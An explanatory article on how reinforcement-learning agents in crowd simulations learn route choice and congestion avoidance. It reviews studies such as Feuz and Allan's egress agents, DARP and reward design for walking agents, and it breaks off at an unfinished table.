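# Reinforcement learning in crowd simulation: how agents learn to avoid congestion, and what happens when conditions change

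## How simulated crowds and reinforcement learning work

Crowd simulation uses computer programs to reproduce how large numbers of people move through a shared space. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. A simulated pedestrian trained this way starts with no instructions for getting through a building. It tries different routes and movements over many runs and settles on those that have earned high rewards. Some pedestrians learn to avoid places that usually fill up. This habit saves time as long as the crowd behaves as it did in training, but when a corridor closes or twice as many people turn up, it can lead a pedestrian to take a worse route.

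Researchers call a simulated pedestrian an *agent*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it perceives into an action. An agent can learn its policy through training, or a programmer can write it by hand.

Architects and safety engineers use crowd simulators to test a building before people have to rely on it. In *Crowd simulation for crisis management*, Sidiropoulos, Kiourt and Moussiades (2020) explain that drills are inadequate because people do not take them seriously, and that studying a real emergency would mean exposing a crowd to danger. Organisers of large events also need to test their plans safely. In *Evacuation Dynamics*, Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008) list fatal accidents at the Hajj in Mecca in eight years between 1990 and 2006, with 1,426 casualties in the worst. In several of the disasters they discuss, the facility was too small for the number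 of people using it, although press reports of such disasters tend to blame panic. A simulation can check a facility's capacity beforehand. Evacuation studies need accurate times, unlike film studios and game developers, who mainly need their simulated crowds to look right.

Some simulators treat the whole crowd as a kind of fluid. Others move each person separately, and only these simulators contain individuals who could learn.

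### Choosing a route and taking a step

Adrian, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics*, sort pedestrians' decisions into three levels: strategic (where to go and when), tactical (which route to take) and operational (how to move in response to people nearby). Usage varies slightly, and *Modelling dynamic route choice of pedestrians* (2011) classes the choice of the next waypoint as strategic. The tactical and operational levels matter most for congestion, because an agent can avoid a crowd by taking another corridor or by stepping around the person in front. A policy that does one of these well may do the other very badly.

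The levels also depend on each other. *Near-future projections in continuous agent-based models for crowd dynamics* (2023) defines the cost of a route as the cost of the best walk available along it, so the tactical choice already includes an estimate of the operational detail. Operational conditions can also change the tactical choice, since a walker who meets a dense crowd may abandon the planned route. *Crowd simulation incorporating a route choice model and similarity evaluation* (2023) describes operational models as mature and says that the higher levels need more work.

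The social force model is the best-known hand-written rule for the operational level and the usual benchmark for learned walkers. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe a walker as if forces were acting on it. One force pulls it towards its desired velocity and equals the difference between desired and actual velocity divided by a relaxation time, which they set at 0.5 seconds. A walker at rest who wants to move at 1.34 metres per second, the average in their simulations, therefore starts with an acceleration of 2.68 metres per second squared. Other forces push it away from people and walls and fade quickly with distance. People outside its field of view have half the effect. The model also allows for attraction to friends or shop windows, but Helbing and Molnár left this out of their simulations. Even so, lanes form in two-way traffic, and people going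 in opposite directions take turns passing through a narrow door in bursts. Helbing and Molnár stress that none of this comes from strategy. Their walkers take the shortest way to their destinations and react to what is around them. A learning agent can also draw on past experience, such as a corridor having been jammed yesterday, which the equations do not store.

### What congestion is, and how a walker could know about it

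Congestion is a state in which people slow one another down. Researchers measure it by density (people per square metre), speed, flow (people crossing a line per second) and added travel time (how many more seconds a trip takes than it would in an empty building). Flow equals density times speed times the width of the passage, so a crowd moving freely and a congested one can have the same flow. For example, a corridor two metres wide carries 2.4 people per second when it holds one person per square metre and everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second. It also carries 2.4 people per second when it holds four people per square metre and they shuffle at 0.3 metres per second.

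The curve relating these quantities is called the fundamental diagram. As density rises, walking speed falls. Flow first rises, because there are more people, and then falls, because they can hardly move. Congestion begins beyond the peak. Estimates of where the peak lies vary widely. Schadschneider and colleagues compared planning guidelines and measurements and found maximum flows from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second per metre of width, at densities from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre. A simulator built on one curve will therefore show a jam where another shows free movement, and an agent trained in the first will learn to avoid places that an agent trained in the second has no reason to avoid. Adrian and colleagues warn against imposing a curve measured in one setting on a model of a different setting.

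Jams typically start at a bottleneck, a place that lets fewer people through than its surroundings. If a door lets two people through each second and three arrive each second, the queue grows by one person a second. After a minute, 60 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait 30 seconds to get through.

A walker could know about that queue in three ways. An agent that has run through the building many times can store an estimate of how much other people usually slow a route, its *learned congestion cost*. It might also see the queue or hear an announcement, which gives it *live congestion information*. Or it might predict from current movements where people will be in ten seconds. Most models that predict do so over a very short range. According to Adrian and colleagues, the agents in many of them anticipate only the next most threatening collision. *Physics of anticipatory active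 matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (2026) places the border between steps and routes at the range where individual paths become too uncertain to predict. Past that range, the agents in its model decide by average density, for instance when they choose between walking straight on and going round a large pillar.

Memories can go out of date. Sight doesn't extend around corners, and a short queue seen now may be a long one on arrival. A prediction is only as accurate as its assumptions about how other people move. Real walkers presumably combine all three, and they differ in what they have to go on. *Modelling dynamic route choice of pedestrians* gives its simulated evacuees different criteria for choosing a way out, either the shortest path, which requires only a map, or the quickest, which requires some idea of the crowd. It also separates people who know the building from people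 who don't.

### One agent, two doors

A simple example of reinforcement learning is a single agent in a hall with a left door and a right door, both leading outside. The *state* is the full condition of the hall, including where everyone stands, how fast they are moving and which doors are open. The agent usually perceives only part of the state, which *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (Kwiatkowski, Alvarado and colleagues, 2022) calls an *observation*. The *action* is going left or going right. The *reward* is a number the agent receives afterwards. Here it can be the negative of the travel time in seconds, so a 40-second trip earns −40. An *episode* is one run, from entering the hall to standing outside. The agent's *policy* maps the observation to a door, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Anything the designer leaves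 out of the reward, such as comfort, has no influence on the result.

A walker who makes a decision every second faces a long series of rewards, and most methods apply *discounting* to them. They multiply each reward by a factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), once for every step it lies in the future. With γ at 0.9, a ten-second delay twenty decisions ahead counts about as much as a 1.2-second delay now. If the factor is too low, an agent will walk towards a jam that it could have avoided.

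*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best. Without it, an agent that once met a long queue at the left door might never learn that the queue was unusual. A common method is to pick a random action occasionally, for example one time in twenty, and the best-looking action otherwise.

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with one number for every combination of state and action. That number, Q, estimates the total reward to expect from taking the action and choosing well afterwards. After each step the method corrects the entry it has just used. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the rule, which in words and symbols reads:

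new Q = old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The term in brackets is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the table's estimate. The learning rate η (eta) sets how much of that gap is added to the estimate. Suppose the table has −30 for the left door and −35 for the right, and η is 0.1. The agent goes left, meets a queue and needs 50 seconds. The episode is then over, so the future term is zero, and the new entry for the left door is −30 + 0.1 × (−50 + 30) = −32. The agent still prefers the left door. Two more 50-second trips through it lower the entry to −33.8 and then −35.42, at which point the agent prefers the right door.

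If the left door takes 25 seconds when the hall is empty, roughly ten of those 35.42 seconds are delay the agent has learned to expect from congestion. The table stores only the total, so it doesn't show whether a crowd or a heavy door caused the delay.

*ε-BMC* (2020) credits Watkins and Dayan with proving in 1992 that Q-learning with a table reaches the best policy with probability one, under fairly mild conditions. The proof assumes that the rules of the environment don't change, which is no longer true once the other people in the hall are learning too. A table also becomes too large to use when the state includes the exact position and speed of every neighbour, so modern methods replace it with a neural network that estimates the values.

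Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, which holds a probability for each action, and don't need a table of values to choose from. The agent explores by drawing its actions from those probabilities. The method then makes an action more likely in that situation if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The best-known of these methods is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while, works out how much better or worse each action did than expected, and then goes over the same batch of experience several times to improve the policy.

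Repeated passes over one batch can ruin a policy, because a few lucky trips may push a probability much too far. PPO therefore clips the credit an update gets for changing a probability. Suppose the agent goes right with probability 0.5 and the right door does better than expected. At the setting that worked best in the 2017 tests, increases beyond a factor of 1.2 earn no further credit, so there is no benefit to raising the probability above 0.6 until the agent has collected new experience. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their method on seven simulated robot tasks, with a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with no restraint averaged −0.39, pulled down by one task on which it ended far below random behaviour. These results concern stable training and don't show how a policy copes with a building that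 has changed.

### From training to use

Much of the research on reinforcement learning and crowds trains something other than a pedestrian. Alolyan, Wang and Alonayzan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers*, train a program that shifts and turns crowd barriers. They call the program an agent, but *controller* is clearer because it directs the crowd without walking in it. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) trains a robot to move among five or twenty simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians follow a fixed hand-written rule and cannot perceive the robot, so that it does not learn to force people out of its way. Evidence from controllers and robots may not apply to walking agents. The barrier controller, for example, receives the position and speed of every pedestrian in the scene,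 which no walker could see.

With all of these methods, developers commonly stop the updates when training ends and run the policy as it stands, as a *frozen policy*. The agent can still react to what it perceives, but it no longer learns from the outcome. If the agent in the hall has learned to prefer the right door and its table is then frozen, fifty slow trips through that door will not change any of the table's entries.

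Suppose the left door jams in every training episode. An agent that compares the queues and picks the shorter one will go right, and so will an agent that has only learned "go right", so both earn the same rewards. The second agent has *overfitted*, meaning that it does well in training by relying on a feature of the training conditions that does not hold elsewhere. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as the right door jamming instead of the left. *Generalisation* is how well a policy performs in conditions that were absent from its training, so any claim about it needs to specify those conditions. Alolyan and colleagues trained their controller on crowds of 100 to 700 people and also ran it with 10 and with 1,500. Across their tests, the average share of people standing still was 7.2 per cent with the controller, compared with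 10.4 per cent with the existing barrier layout. That average combines crowd sizes used in training with sizes that were not, and every test took place in the same physical scene. The researchers say that other scenes would need broader testing.

### Two corridors and 100 walkers

For example, a hundred people have to get from a hall to an exit, and two corridors lead there. If x people use corridor A, each needs 20 + 0.4x seconds. If y people use corridor B, each needs 30 + 0.2y seconds. Corridor A is ten seconds quicker when empty, but each extra person slows it down twice as much as an extra person slows corridor B.

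If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, the trip takes 44 seconds in A and 38 in B. Someone who switched from A to B would be the 41st person there and would take 38.2 seconds, almost six seconds less. People therefore have a reason to switch until the two times are equal. Setting 20 + 0.4x equal to 30 + 0.2 × (100 − x) gives x = 50. With 50 people in each corridor, both trips take 40 seconds.

This is the *equal-time split*, a division of walkers among routes in which nobody can save time by switching alone. A person who switched from route A to route B would take 40.2 seconds, and one who switched from B to A would take 40.4 seconds.

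## Teaching agents which routes are usually congested

The 100 walkers in the two-corridor example can reach the equal-time split only if they know how long each corridor takes with other people in it. In the example, two formulas give those times. Someone who works in a real building learns them from earlier trips and knows, for instance, that the narrow staircase jams at five o'clock. Feuz and Allan (2012), in *Simulating Knowledge and Information in Pedestrian Egress*, point out that most simulators ignore this kind of experience and assume that pedestrians know either every way out or none. A few programs let the user enter the routes each pedestrian knows, but this takes a long time for a crowd of 500.

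Feuz and Allan instead let agents practise in the building before the main run. After ten practice runs an agent knows the building roughly as well as a recent visitor would, and after a hundred it knows it more like an employee. Stopping the practice early leaves agents with imperfect policies. These are useful here because real people's knowledge is patchy too, although researchers usually want reinforcement learning to find the best possible policy. Even a poorly informed agent has to be able to get out, so Feuz and Allan chose a *model-based* method, in which the agent builds a map of the building and uses it to work out a route. Q-learning is called *model-free* because it builds no such map.

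### A map with a cost on every path

*Pedestrian Leadership and Egress Assistance Simulation Environment (PLEASE)* (Feuz, 2011) describes the simulator. The social force model moves the agents and keeps them from colliding. The agents learn only about routes.

An agent's map consists of *decision points* and the paths between them. Decision points are the doorways and corridor intersections where the agent has to choose a direction. Each path has a stored cost. Feuz and Allan rejected a map of whole rooms because the cost of going from one room to the next would be the same wherever the agent stood. A fine grid would be more accurate but would need too much memory and computing time. People have to pass through doorways anyway, so a map of doorways doesn't force them onto an artificial path.

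The map starts empty. Whenever an agent passes a decision point, it estimates the cost of walking from there to every other decision point in the room that it can see or already knows. The estimate is the sum of two parts:

distance cost = distance weight × length of path ÷ diagonal of building

congestion cost = congestion weight × sum of (own desired speed − other person's speed)² ÷ (own desired speed × number of people in the simulation)

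The sum covers only people on the path who are moving slower than the agent's preferred speed. Because each shortfall in speed is squared, one person who is 1 metre per second too slow counts as much as four people who are each 0.5 metres per second too slow.

Suppose an agent wants to walk at 1.34 metres per second and looks along a 20-metre path. The building's diagonal is 100 metres, and 30 of the simulation's 500 people are walking along this path at 0.34 metres per second. With both weights set to 1, the distance cost is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2. Each slow walker adds 1² = 1 to the sum, so the congestion cost is 30 ÷ (1.34 × 500), or about 0.045. The total is 0.245.

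An empty path of 24.5 metres would score the same, so the penalty for a serious jam is very small. At the crowd's speed, the 20 metres take 59 seconds instead of 15, and the agent could have walked another 59 metres in the 44 seconds lost. The congestion weight would have to be about 13 times the distance weight to reflect this delay. Feuz and Allan let the user set both weights and don't report the values used in their experiments, so it is unclear how strongly their agents avoided crowds.

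The formula also seems to contain a mistake. Feuz and Allan explain that they divide by the worst case, in which everyone in the building is standing still on the same path. In that case, the congestion cost (before weighting) should be 1. But each of the 500 people would add 1.34² to the sum, and dividing by 1.34 × 500 leaves 1.34. To give 1, the formula would have to divide by the square of the desired speed instead of the speed itself. As written, it makes fast walkers slightly more averse to crowds than slow ones. Dividing by the number of people in the simulation has a larger effect. If the building held 1,000 people instead of 500, the same 30 slow walkers would add only half as much to the cost.

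The first time an agent estimates a path's cost, it stores the estimate as it is. After that it moves the stored cost part of the way towards each new estimate:

new stored cost = old stored cost + α × (new estimate − old stored cost)

The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. This update is the Q-learning correction without the term for future rewards, which the agent doesn't need because it adds up the cost of the rest of the route from its map. If an agent has stored a cost of 0.2 for the empty path and α is 0.2, one encounter with the 30 slow walkers raises the cost to 0.209, and five encounters raise it to 0.230. The stored cost is a running average that gives recent visits the most weight. The part of it caused by other people is the agent's learned congestion cost.

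Feuz and Allan give no value for α either, although it can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In an example from *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a traveller chooses between two routes every day. After one disappointing trip on the preferred route, the probability of choosing it again is 0.03 if α is 0.9, and 0.62 if α is 0.1. A traveller with a high rate treats one bad day as typical, while one with a low rate may take weeks to notice that a route has become slower. The simulated drivers in *URB* (2025), a benchmark for routing cars through cities, revise an expected travel time only if it differs from the time they experienced by more than a threshold.

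Each of Feuz and Allan's agents records how fast other people are moving when it passes a doorway, but not how long its own walk takes. The algorithm also applies each correction in both directions, so if a corridor is full of people heading for the exit, the agent will expect it to be just as slow on the way back in. This hardly matters in an evacuation, where nearly everyone is going the same way, but it could mislead an agent in a railway station.

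To choose a route, the agent calculates a total cost for each decision point in its room. It estimates the cost of getting there, searches the map for a route from there to an exit and adds the stored costs along that route. If the map shows no exit beyond the decision point, the agent adds a fixed penalty for unexplored routes. It then heads for the point with the lowest total.

For example, in the same building and with the same weights as before, an agent is in a room with a left door 6 metres away and a right door 10 metres away. The stored costs from the doors to the exit are 0.30 for the left and 0.22 for the right. The left route costs 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 and the right route costs 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32, so the agent goes right. If it sees the 30 slow walkers on its way to the right door and includes them in the calculation, the cost of the right route rises to 0.365 and the agent goes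 left. It uses live congestion information for the part of the route it can see and the stored costs for the rest.

The search is breadth-first, which in its usual form finds the route with the fewest decision points. That route isn't always the best, so an agent might overlook a quieter one with several extra doors.

During training, an agent picks a random decision point with probability 0.15 instead of the lowest-cost one. An agent that makes six choices on its way out will make at least one random choice on 62 per cent of its trips. All 500 agents train at the same time, so each learns from a crowd that is also moving partly at random. Feuz and Allan warn that with too much exploration the agents learn inaccurate congestion costs.

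### Six kinds of evacuee

Feuz and Allan tested the method in four buildings. They designed building A to cause congestion. All the doors of its inner rooms look equally good, but the lower ones lead to a wider corridor and exit. Building B has a general layout, and C and D approximate real buildings at California State University, Long Beach.

The first experiment tested whether practice produces useful knowledge. In each building, 500 agents practised for 100 runs and learned only distances. They soon knew most of the decision points and the paths between them, but discovered the exits more slowly. Evacuation times in buildings B and C fell substantially with more practice. In building D they fell until about 50 runs and then hardly changed, and in the simple building A extra practice made little difference.

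In the second experiment, 500 agents learned distances and average congestion over 100 practice runs. Feuz and Allan then placed 500 agents at random in the rooms and timed the evacuation. They compared agents that knew only the distances they had learned, agents that knew both the distances and the congestion they had learned, and agents that received complete information from the system, as a phone or public display might provide it. Agents of each kind either ignored current congestion or reacted to it, giving six conditions, and the results for each were averaged over 20 runs.

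| Knowledge | Ignoring current congestion | Effect of reacting to current congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distances | Slower than learned congestion in all four buildings | Faster in A, slower in B, C and D |
| Learned distances and congestion | Faster than learned distances in all four buildings | Faster in A and D, little change in B and C |
| Complete information from the system | Uses only the distances; fast in most buildings | Faster in A, little change in B, C and D |

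In every building, agents that had learned which routes were usually congested left faster than agents that had learned only distances. Feuz and Allan present the results as curves showing what share of agents had left at each moment, without a table of evacuation times, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gain.

Some of the gain may come from more complete maps. An agent that knows only distances has little reason to leave the shortest route it has found, except when it explores. An agent that also stores congestion will rate that route lower as it gets crowded and try others, and it may discover more exits on the way. Feuz and Allan report map completeness only for agents that learned distances. Their agents with complete distances and no congestion information got out of most buildings quickly, which suggests that a good map helps a lot by itself.

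In buildings A and D, the fastest evacuees were agents that had learned which routes were usually congested and also reacted to the congestion they could see. They were faster even than agents given complete information by the system. Because they used both memory and live information, their times don't show that memory alone is better.

It is still surprising that complete and current information came second. Feuz and Allan write that this is "probably" due to oscillation, in which many people switch to the same route at once and jam it, as happens in simulations of road traffic. They didn't count how often people switched, so this is a conjecture. Timing might also be responsible. At the start of an evacuation, everyone is still in a room and the corridors are empty, so live information shows no congestion. In the two-corridor example, 100 people choosing at that moment would see a trip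 of 20 seconds through corridor A and 30 seconds through B. If they all took A, they would need 60 seconds. Agents that remembered the equal-time split would expect 40 seconds in either corridor, so they would have no reason to crowd into A.

In three buildings, agents that had learned only distances were slower when they reacted to visible congestion. Feuz and Allan explain that the agents started out evenly spread, so the congestion was evenly spread too. An agent that left one queue walked further and joined another just as long. In building D, the routes to the exits were less evenly distributed, and agents that had learned where congestion was typical could tell when leaving a queue was worthwhile.

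All of these tests took place in the buildings where the agents had trained, with the same number of people and the same random starting positions. Feuz and Allan didn't close a door or double the crowd. Their results support using remembered congestion in the conditions where the agents learned it, but leave open what happens in others. They also describe only one training of 500 agents per building, so the 20 test runs don't show how much the outcome would vary with repeated training. They didn't compare their agents with real evacuees, so we can't tell whether faster evacuations are more realistic.

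### A single walker in a street grid

A later design, DARP, replaces the map with a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Route Planning for Minimizing Travel Time*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one agent to find its way through crowded streets. DARP uses a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. This one is *dueling*, meaning it splits each estimate into the value of being at a particular crossing and how much better or worse a direction is than the average direction from there. If the crossing is worth −60 and turning right is 5 better than average, the estimate for turning right is −55. What the agent learns about the crossing then improves its estimates for all the directions at once.

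Geng and colleagues tested DARP on a virtual grid of five by five blocks, with 36 crossings and 60 streets between 100 metres and 1 kilometre long. Each street started with 200 to 1,000 people, and the numbers then changed according to a statistical model that the researchers had fitted to visitor flows at Shanghai Zoo. In the congested tests, some streets started with about 5,000 people. The reward was mainly a penalty equal to the walking time, with a small incentive to head towards the destination and a bonus for arriving.

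In the congested tests, the trained agent needed 52.1 per cent less time than a walker on the shortest path and 65.3 per cent less than one who chose directions at random. When no street was congested at the start, it needed at most 37.3 per cent less time than the shortest-path walker.

These savings are large because crowded streets in this simulation are extremely slow. Walking speed is 1.34 metres per second multiplied by density to the power of −0.8, where density is the number of people per metre of street. A 500-metre street takes about six minutes with 500 people in it and 39 minutes with 5,000. Any method that avoids such streets will easily beat the shortest path, which is chosen without regard to crowds. A planner that calculated the quickest route from the average walking time on each street would have been a stronger baseline, and Feuz and Allan's agents already did something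 similar. The formula also sets no upper limit on speed. On a 1-kilometre street with 200 people, it gives 4.9 metres per second, which is a run. Some of the time saved in the uncongested tests may have come from streets where the agent could run.

The network's only input is the agent's position, without a count of people or the time of day, although Geng and colleagues call the method "dynamically adjustable". Once training has ended, the policy ranks the same direction highest at a given crossing however the crowd has moved. The agent has learned which streets are usually slow, and a table with 120 entries, one for each possible move, could have stored that. Geng and colleagues also claim that the method can adapt to a changed road network because it needs no human involvement. They didn't test this, and a frozen policy would need retraining first.

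The other people in the simulation don't react to the agent, and adding one walker doesn't affect the crowd. In the two-corridor example, taking corridor B saves time for one walker while 60 others are in A, but if all 100 walkers took B, each would need 50 seconds. The 52 per cent saving therefore applies to one well-informed walker and may not hold for a whole crowd following the same policy.

### Leaving the queue for a farther door

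The designs described so far separate route choice from walking. Martínez Gil (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-agent Framework for Pedestrian Simulation*, instead trained agents to control every step and examined whether they would also learn to choose a route. *MARL-Ped*, a journal article on the same framework, contrasts this approach with simulators that handle the levels of behaviour separately.

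In one experiment, 23 agents started in an area 18 metres wide and 6 metres deep, separated from their goal by a wall with two exits. The exits were 6 metres apart and 1 metre wide, so only one agent at a time could pass through each. The goal was 1.5 metres from the near exit and 6.2 metres from the far one, and a queue formed at the near exit. The far exit added 4.7 metres to the walk beyond the wall, or 3.5 seconds at 1.34 metres per second, so an agent at the edge of the queue could save time by using it.

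Each agent perceived its own movement, its distance from the goal, its seven nearest neighbours and the two nearest walls. It received 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for leaving the permitted area. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per decision made reaching the goal sooner more valuable, although the reward itself did not include time or queues. Each agent learned its own policy over 50,000 episodes with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next.

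In 1,000 test runs, an average of 17 agents used the near exit and 4 used the far one. These averages leave about two of the 23 agents unaccounted for, although 98.6 per cent of agents reached the goal. Those that took the far exit had been standing at the left-hand edge of the queue. After the queue cleared, agents went back to using the near exit, which shows that they had learned to respond to a crowd they could see rather than to avoid that exit all the time. They may also have learned something about the place, since the walls and the distance to the goal gave them some indication of where they were.

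Martínez Gil reports how many agents used each exit but not how long they took, so it is hard to judge whether the agents came close to an equal-time split.

In *Emergent behaviors and scalability for multi-agent reinforcement learning-based pedestrian models*, Martinez-Gil, Lozano and Fernandez (2017) repeated the experiment with larger crowds by copying the trained policies into more agents, without further training. With 230 agents, 79.1 per cent reached the goal and some still made the detour. With 2,300 agents, only 5.7 per cent reached the goal and none made the detour. Martinez-Gil and colleagues suggest that the agents kept encountering situations that had been rare in training. They had also enlarged the space to fit so many agents, so the effects of the larger crowd and the unfamiliar dimensions can't be separated. Agents also had to arrive within a fixed number of steps to count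 as successful, so some may have failed only because a larger crowd takes longer to get through two exits.

### Remembering the crowd or looking at it

An agent can respond to congestion without training. PTV Group's *Modeling examples*, part of the documentation for the commercial simulator Vissim, describes pedestrians who follow the path with the lowest estimated remaining travel time. The estimates take other people into account and change as the crowd moves. A designer who wants realistic pedestrians still has to decide how much of the building they know about, because a real visitor can't see a queue on another floor.

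Several recent studies model agents that learn about congestion from repeated experience, but they deal with commuters and cars. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) models commuters as Q-learners because they often don't know exactly how their choices affect traffic and rely on experience instead. *RouteRL* (2025), a software framework for cities where human drivers share the roads with self-driving cars, lets agents observe the latest traffic conditions before choosing a route. These results may not apply to pedestrians, because a pedestrian can step out of a queue at any time, as the agents in the two-exit experiment did, while a driver usually has to stay on a road until the next junction.

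*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that learn route choices from data, finds less evidence on how travellers respond to crowding and on whether learned choices transfer to another network. In one study it covers, agents with a memory reproduced some of the route switching seen in day-to-day congestion experiments. Those experiments were simplified games, and there was little validation against real interventions.

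Memory is most useful where a walker can't see the congestion or where it hasn't formed yet. But stored averages can go out of date, and they also hide variation. If a corridor has a penalty of 0.2 on quiet days and 0.6 on equally frequent busy days, its average is 0.4. An agent with only stored averages can't distinguish it from a corridor with a penalty of 0.4 every day, but an agent that can see into the first corridor will know whether today is a quiet day. Feuz and Allan's agents could see only as far as the next decision point, so they would discover an unusual jam beyond that door only when they reached the door.

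## Rewarding movement that keeps a crowd flowing

Feuz and Allan used the social force model to move each agent through its chosen door, but agents can also learn this movement from rewards. A learning agent chooses its speed and direction several times a second, and across a crowd these choices affect whether people pass through a doorway steadily or jam in front of it.

### What a walking agent perceives and controls

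Lee, Won and Lee (2018), in *Crowd Simulation by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier work that had trained crowd agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network of many layers learns the policy. Their agent senses its surroundings with 20 rays spread over the 180 degrees in front of it. Each ray returns the distance to the first thing it hits, and the 20 distances form a *depth map*. The agent also receives the location of its goal and several recent depth maps, which allow it to detect movement. But the rays don't distinguish people from walls. The agent therefore can't tell a queue, which will move on, from a dead end, and Lee and colleagues report that this sometimes makes it behave unrealistically.

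Other designs give the agent a list of its neighbours. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022), the list holds the positions and velocities of the ten nearest people. The order of the neighbours doesn't matter, so the network processes each one separately and adds up the results. Because people from one dense cluster can fill such a list, some designers divide the agent's surroundings into sectors and report only the nearest person in each.

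The controls vary as well. Lee's agents set a forward speed and a rate of turning. Some other agents can immediately move in any direction, while others control only their acceleration, so their speed changes gradually. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested four kinds of control with three ways of describing positions: map coordinates, map coordinates centred on the agent, and the agent's own point of view, where "left" means to the left of the direction it is facing. They trained each of the 12 combinations 150 times with different settings, on a task in which 12 agents on a circle swap sides. Agents did best when they saw the world from their own point of view and set their speed and turning directly.

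The researchers then trained agents in four scenarios: the circle, a corridor and a crossing with 50 agents each, and an open area with 20 agents and scattered obstacles. Lists of neighbours consistently worked better than rays. Adding rays that detected only walls helped at the crossing but brought little benefit overall. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this is because the walls never moved and every agent knew its own position on the map, so it could learn where the walls were without perceiving them. Such an agent would presumably walk into a wall added after training.

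Agents did better in these tests if they earned more reward and used less energy, but that didn't necessarily make them look more human. On the circle, agents with neighbour lists moved in perfectly symmetrical patterns. Agents with rays were less capable, but their movement varied more and looked more natural.

### Why rewarded agents hurry

Lee's agents receive a reward every tenth of a second:

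reward = 4 × metres gained towards the goal − 3 for a collision − a penalty for moving or turning too fast

The penalty also applies to walking backwards at more than 0.5 metres per second. An agent earns nothing for standing in a queue. If it walks straight towards its goal at 1.5 metres per second, the fastest speed without a penalty, it gets 0.15 metres closer with each step and earns 0.6 per step. A collision cancels the reward from half a second of such walking.

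With this reward, a single policy handled scattered obstacles, two groups meeting in a hallway, a crossing and a circle. The agents also moved plausibly around moving obstacles and when there were twice as many of them at the crossing. Lee and colleagues judged the movement by eye and found it comparable to that of two hand-written methods.

Some agents didn't take the quickest way to their goals. Lee and colleagues warn that the reward can favour circling the goal over reaching it, which they attribute to the steady reward an agent can collect while circling. But under their formula, moving a metre away from the goal loses as much reward as moving a metre closer earns, so a full circle earns no net reward before discounting. The lack of a bonus for arriving may matter more, since an agent 20 centimetres from its goal can earn only 0.8 more reward by reaching it.

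A bonus for reaching the goal can encourage agents to rush, because discounting reduces its value the longer they take. Kwiatkowski and colleagues analysed a single agent 8 metres from its goal, with a bonus of 10, 12 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99. At 1.33 metres per second, the walk takes six seconds and the discounted bonus is worth about 4.8 at the start. At the top speed of 2 metres per second, the walk takes four seconds and the bonus is worth 6.2. Many designers prevent rushing by making a comfortable walking speed the maximum, but then agents can't hurry when they need to. Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead penalised any departure from 1.33 metres per second. In their analysis, the best speed jumps to the maximum if the weight of that penalty falls below about 0.09.

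Hurrying saves time in an empty corridor, but it only packs the crowd more tightly at a door that is already letting through as many people as it can.

Penalties for collisions must be set just as carefully. With 12 agents on the circle, a penalty of about 0.05 gave the best results, and agents reached their goals less reliably when it was much smaller or larger. At the crossing, Kwiatkowski and colleagues raised the penalty as far as 20, and most agents stopped moving, because an agent that stands still is unlikely to collide. With some other designs, one group walked through efficiently while the other never set off, so only half the agents arrived. In both cases the crowd used very little energy, so a researcher who measured only energy would have rated it highly.

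### Charging agents for effort

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a reward that would produce a natural speed without a designer having to specify one. They started from a formula for the energy a walker uses per second, in joules per kilogram of body mass:

energy per second = 2.23 + 1.26 × speed²

The first number is the energy the body uses even at rest. Walking slowly uses more of this energy per metre because each metre takes longer, while walking fast increases the second part. Walking one metre takes 5.09 joules per kilogram at 0.5 metres per second, 3.35 at 1.33 and 3.64 at 2. The most efficient speed, 1.33 metres per second, is close to people's normal walking speed.

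If the reward is minus the energy used, agents learn to stand still. Early in training they wander about at random, spend energy and rarely reach the goal, so they do better by not moving. Discounting makes this worse because it gives less weight to the energy an agent would save far in the future by arriving early. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, standing still can be the best policy even for an agent that knows the way.

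Kwiatkowski and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for each metre gained towards the goal. They showed that the best speed no longer depends on discounting if this reward is 2√(2.23 × 1.26), or 3.35, per metre. This equals the penalty for walking a metre at 1.33 metres per second. An agent walking straight to its goal at that speed therefore has a net reward of zero at every moment, and at any other speed its net reward is negative. At 2 metres per second, for example, it is −0.57 per second.

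This reward also penalises queueing relatively lightly. An agent loses 2.23 per second when it stands still and 4.46 when it walks sideways at 1.33 metres per second. The earlier penalty for departing from a preferred speed has the opposite effect, because it penalises standing still but not walking sideways. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare the resulting behaviour to riding a bicycle, because agents take detours to keep up their speed instead of slowing down.

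They tested ten rewards in five scenarios, with eight training runs for each combination. All ten included a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. The table shows the average energy use for five of the rewards in three of the scenarios. Lower is better, and the figures include an estimate of the energy that agents that ran out of time would still have needed.

| Reward | Circle, 40 agents | Narrow opening, 20 agents | Moving obstacle, 20 agents |
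|---|---|---|---|
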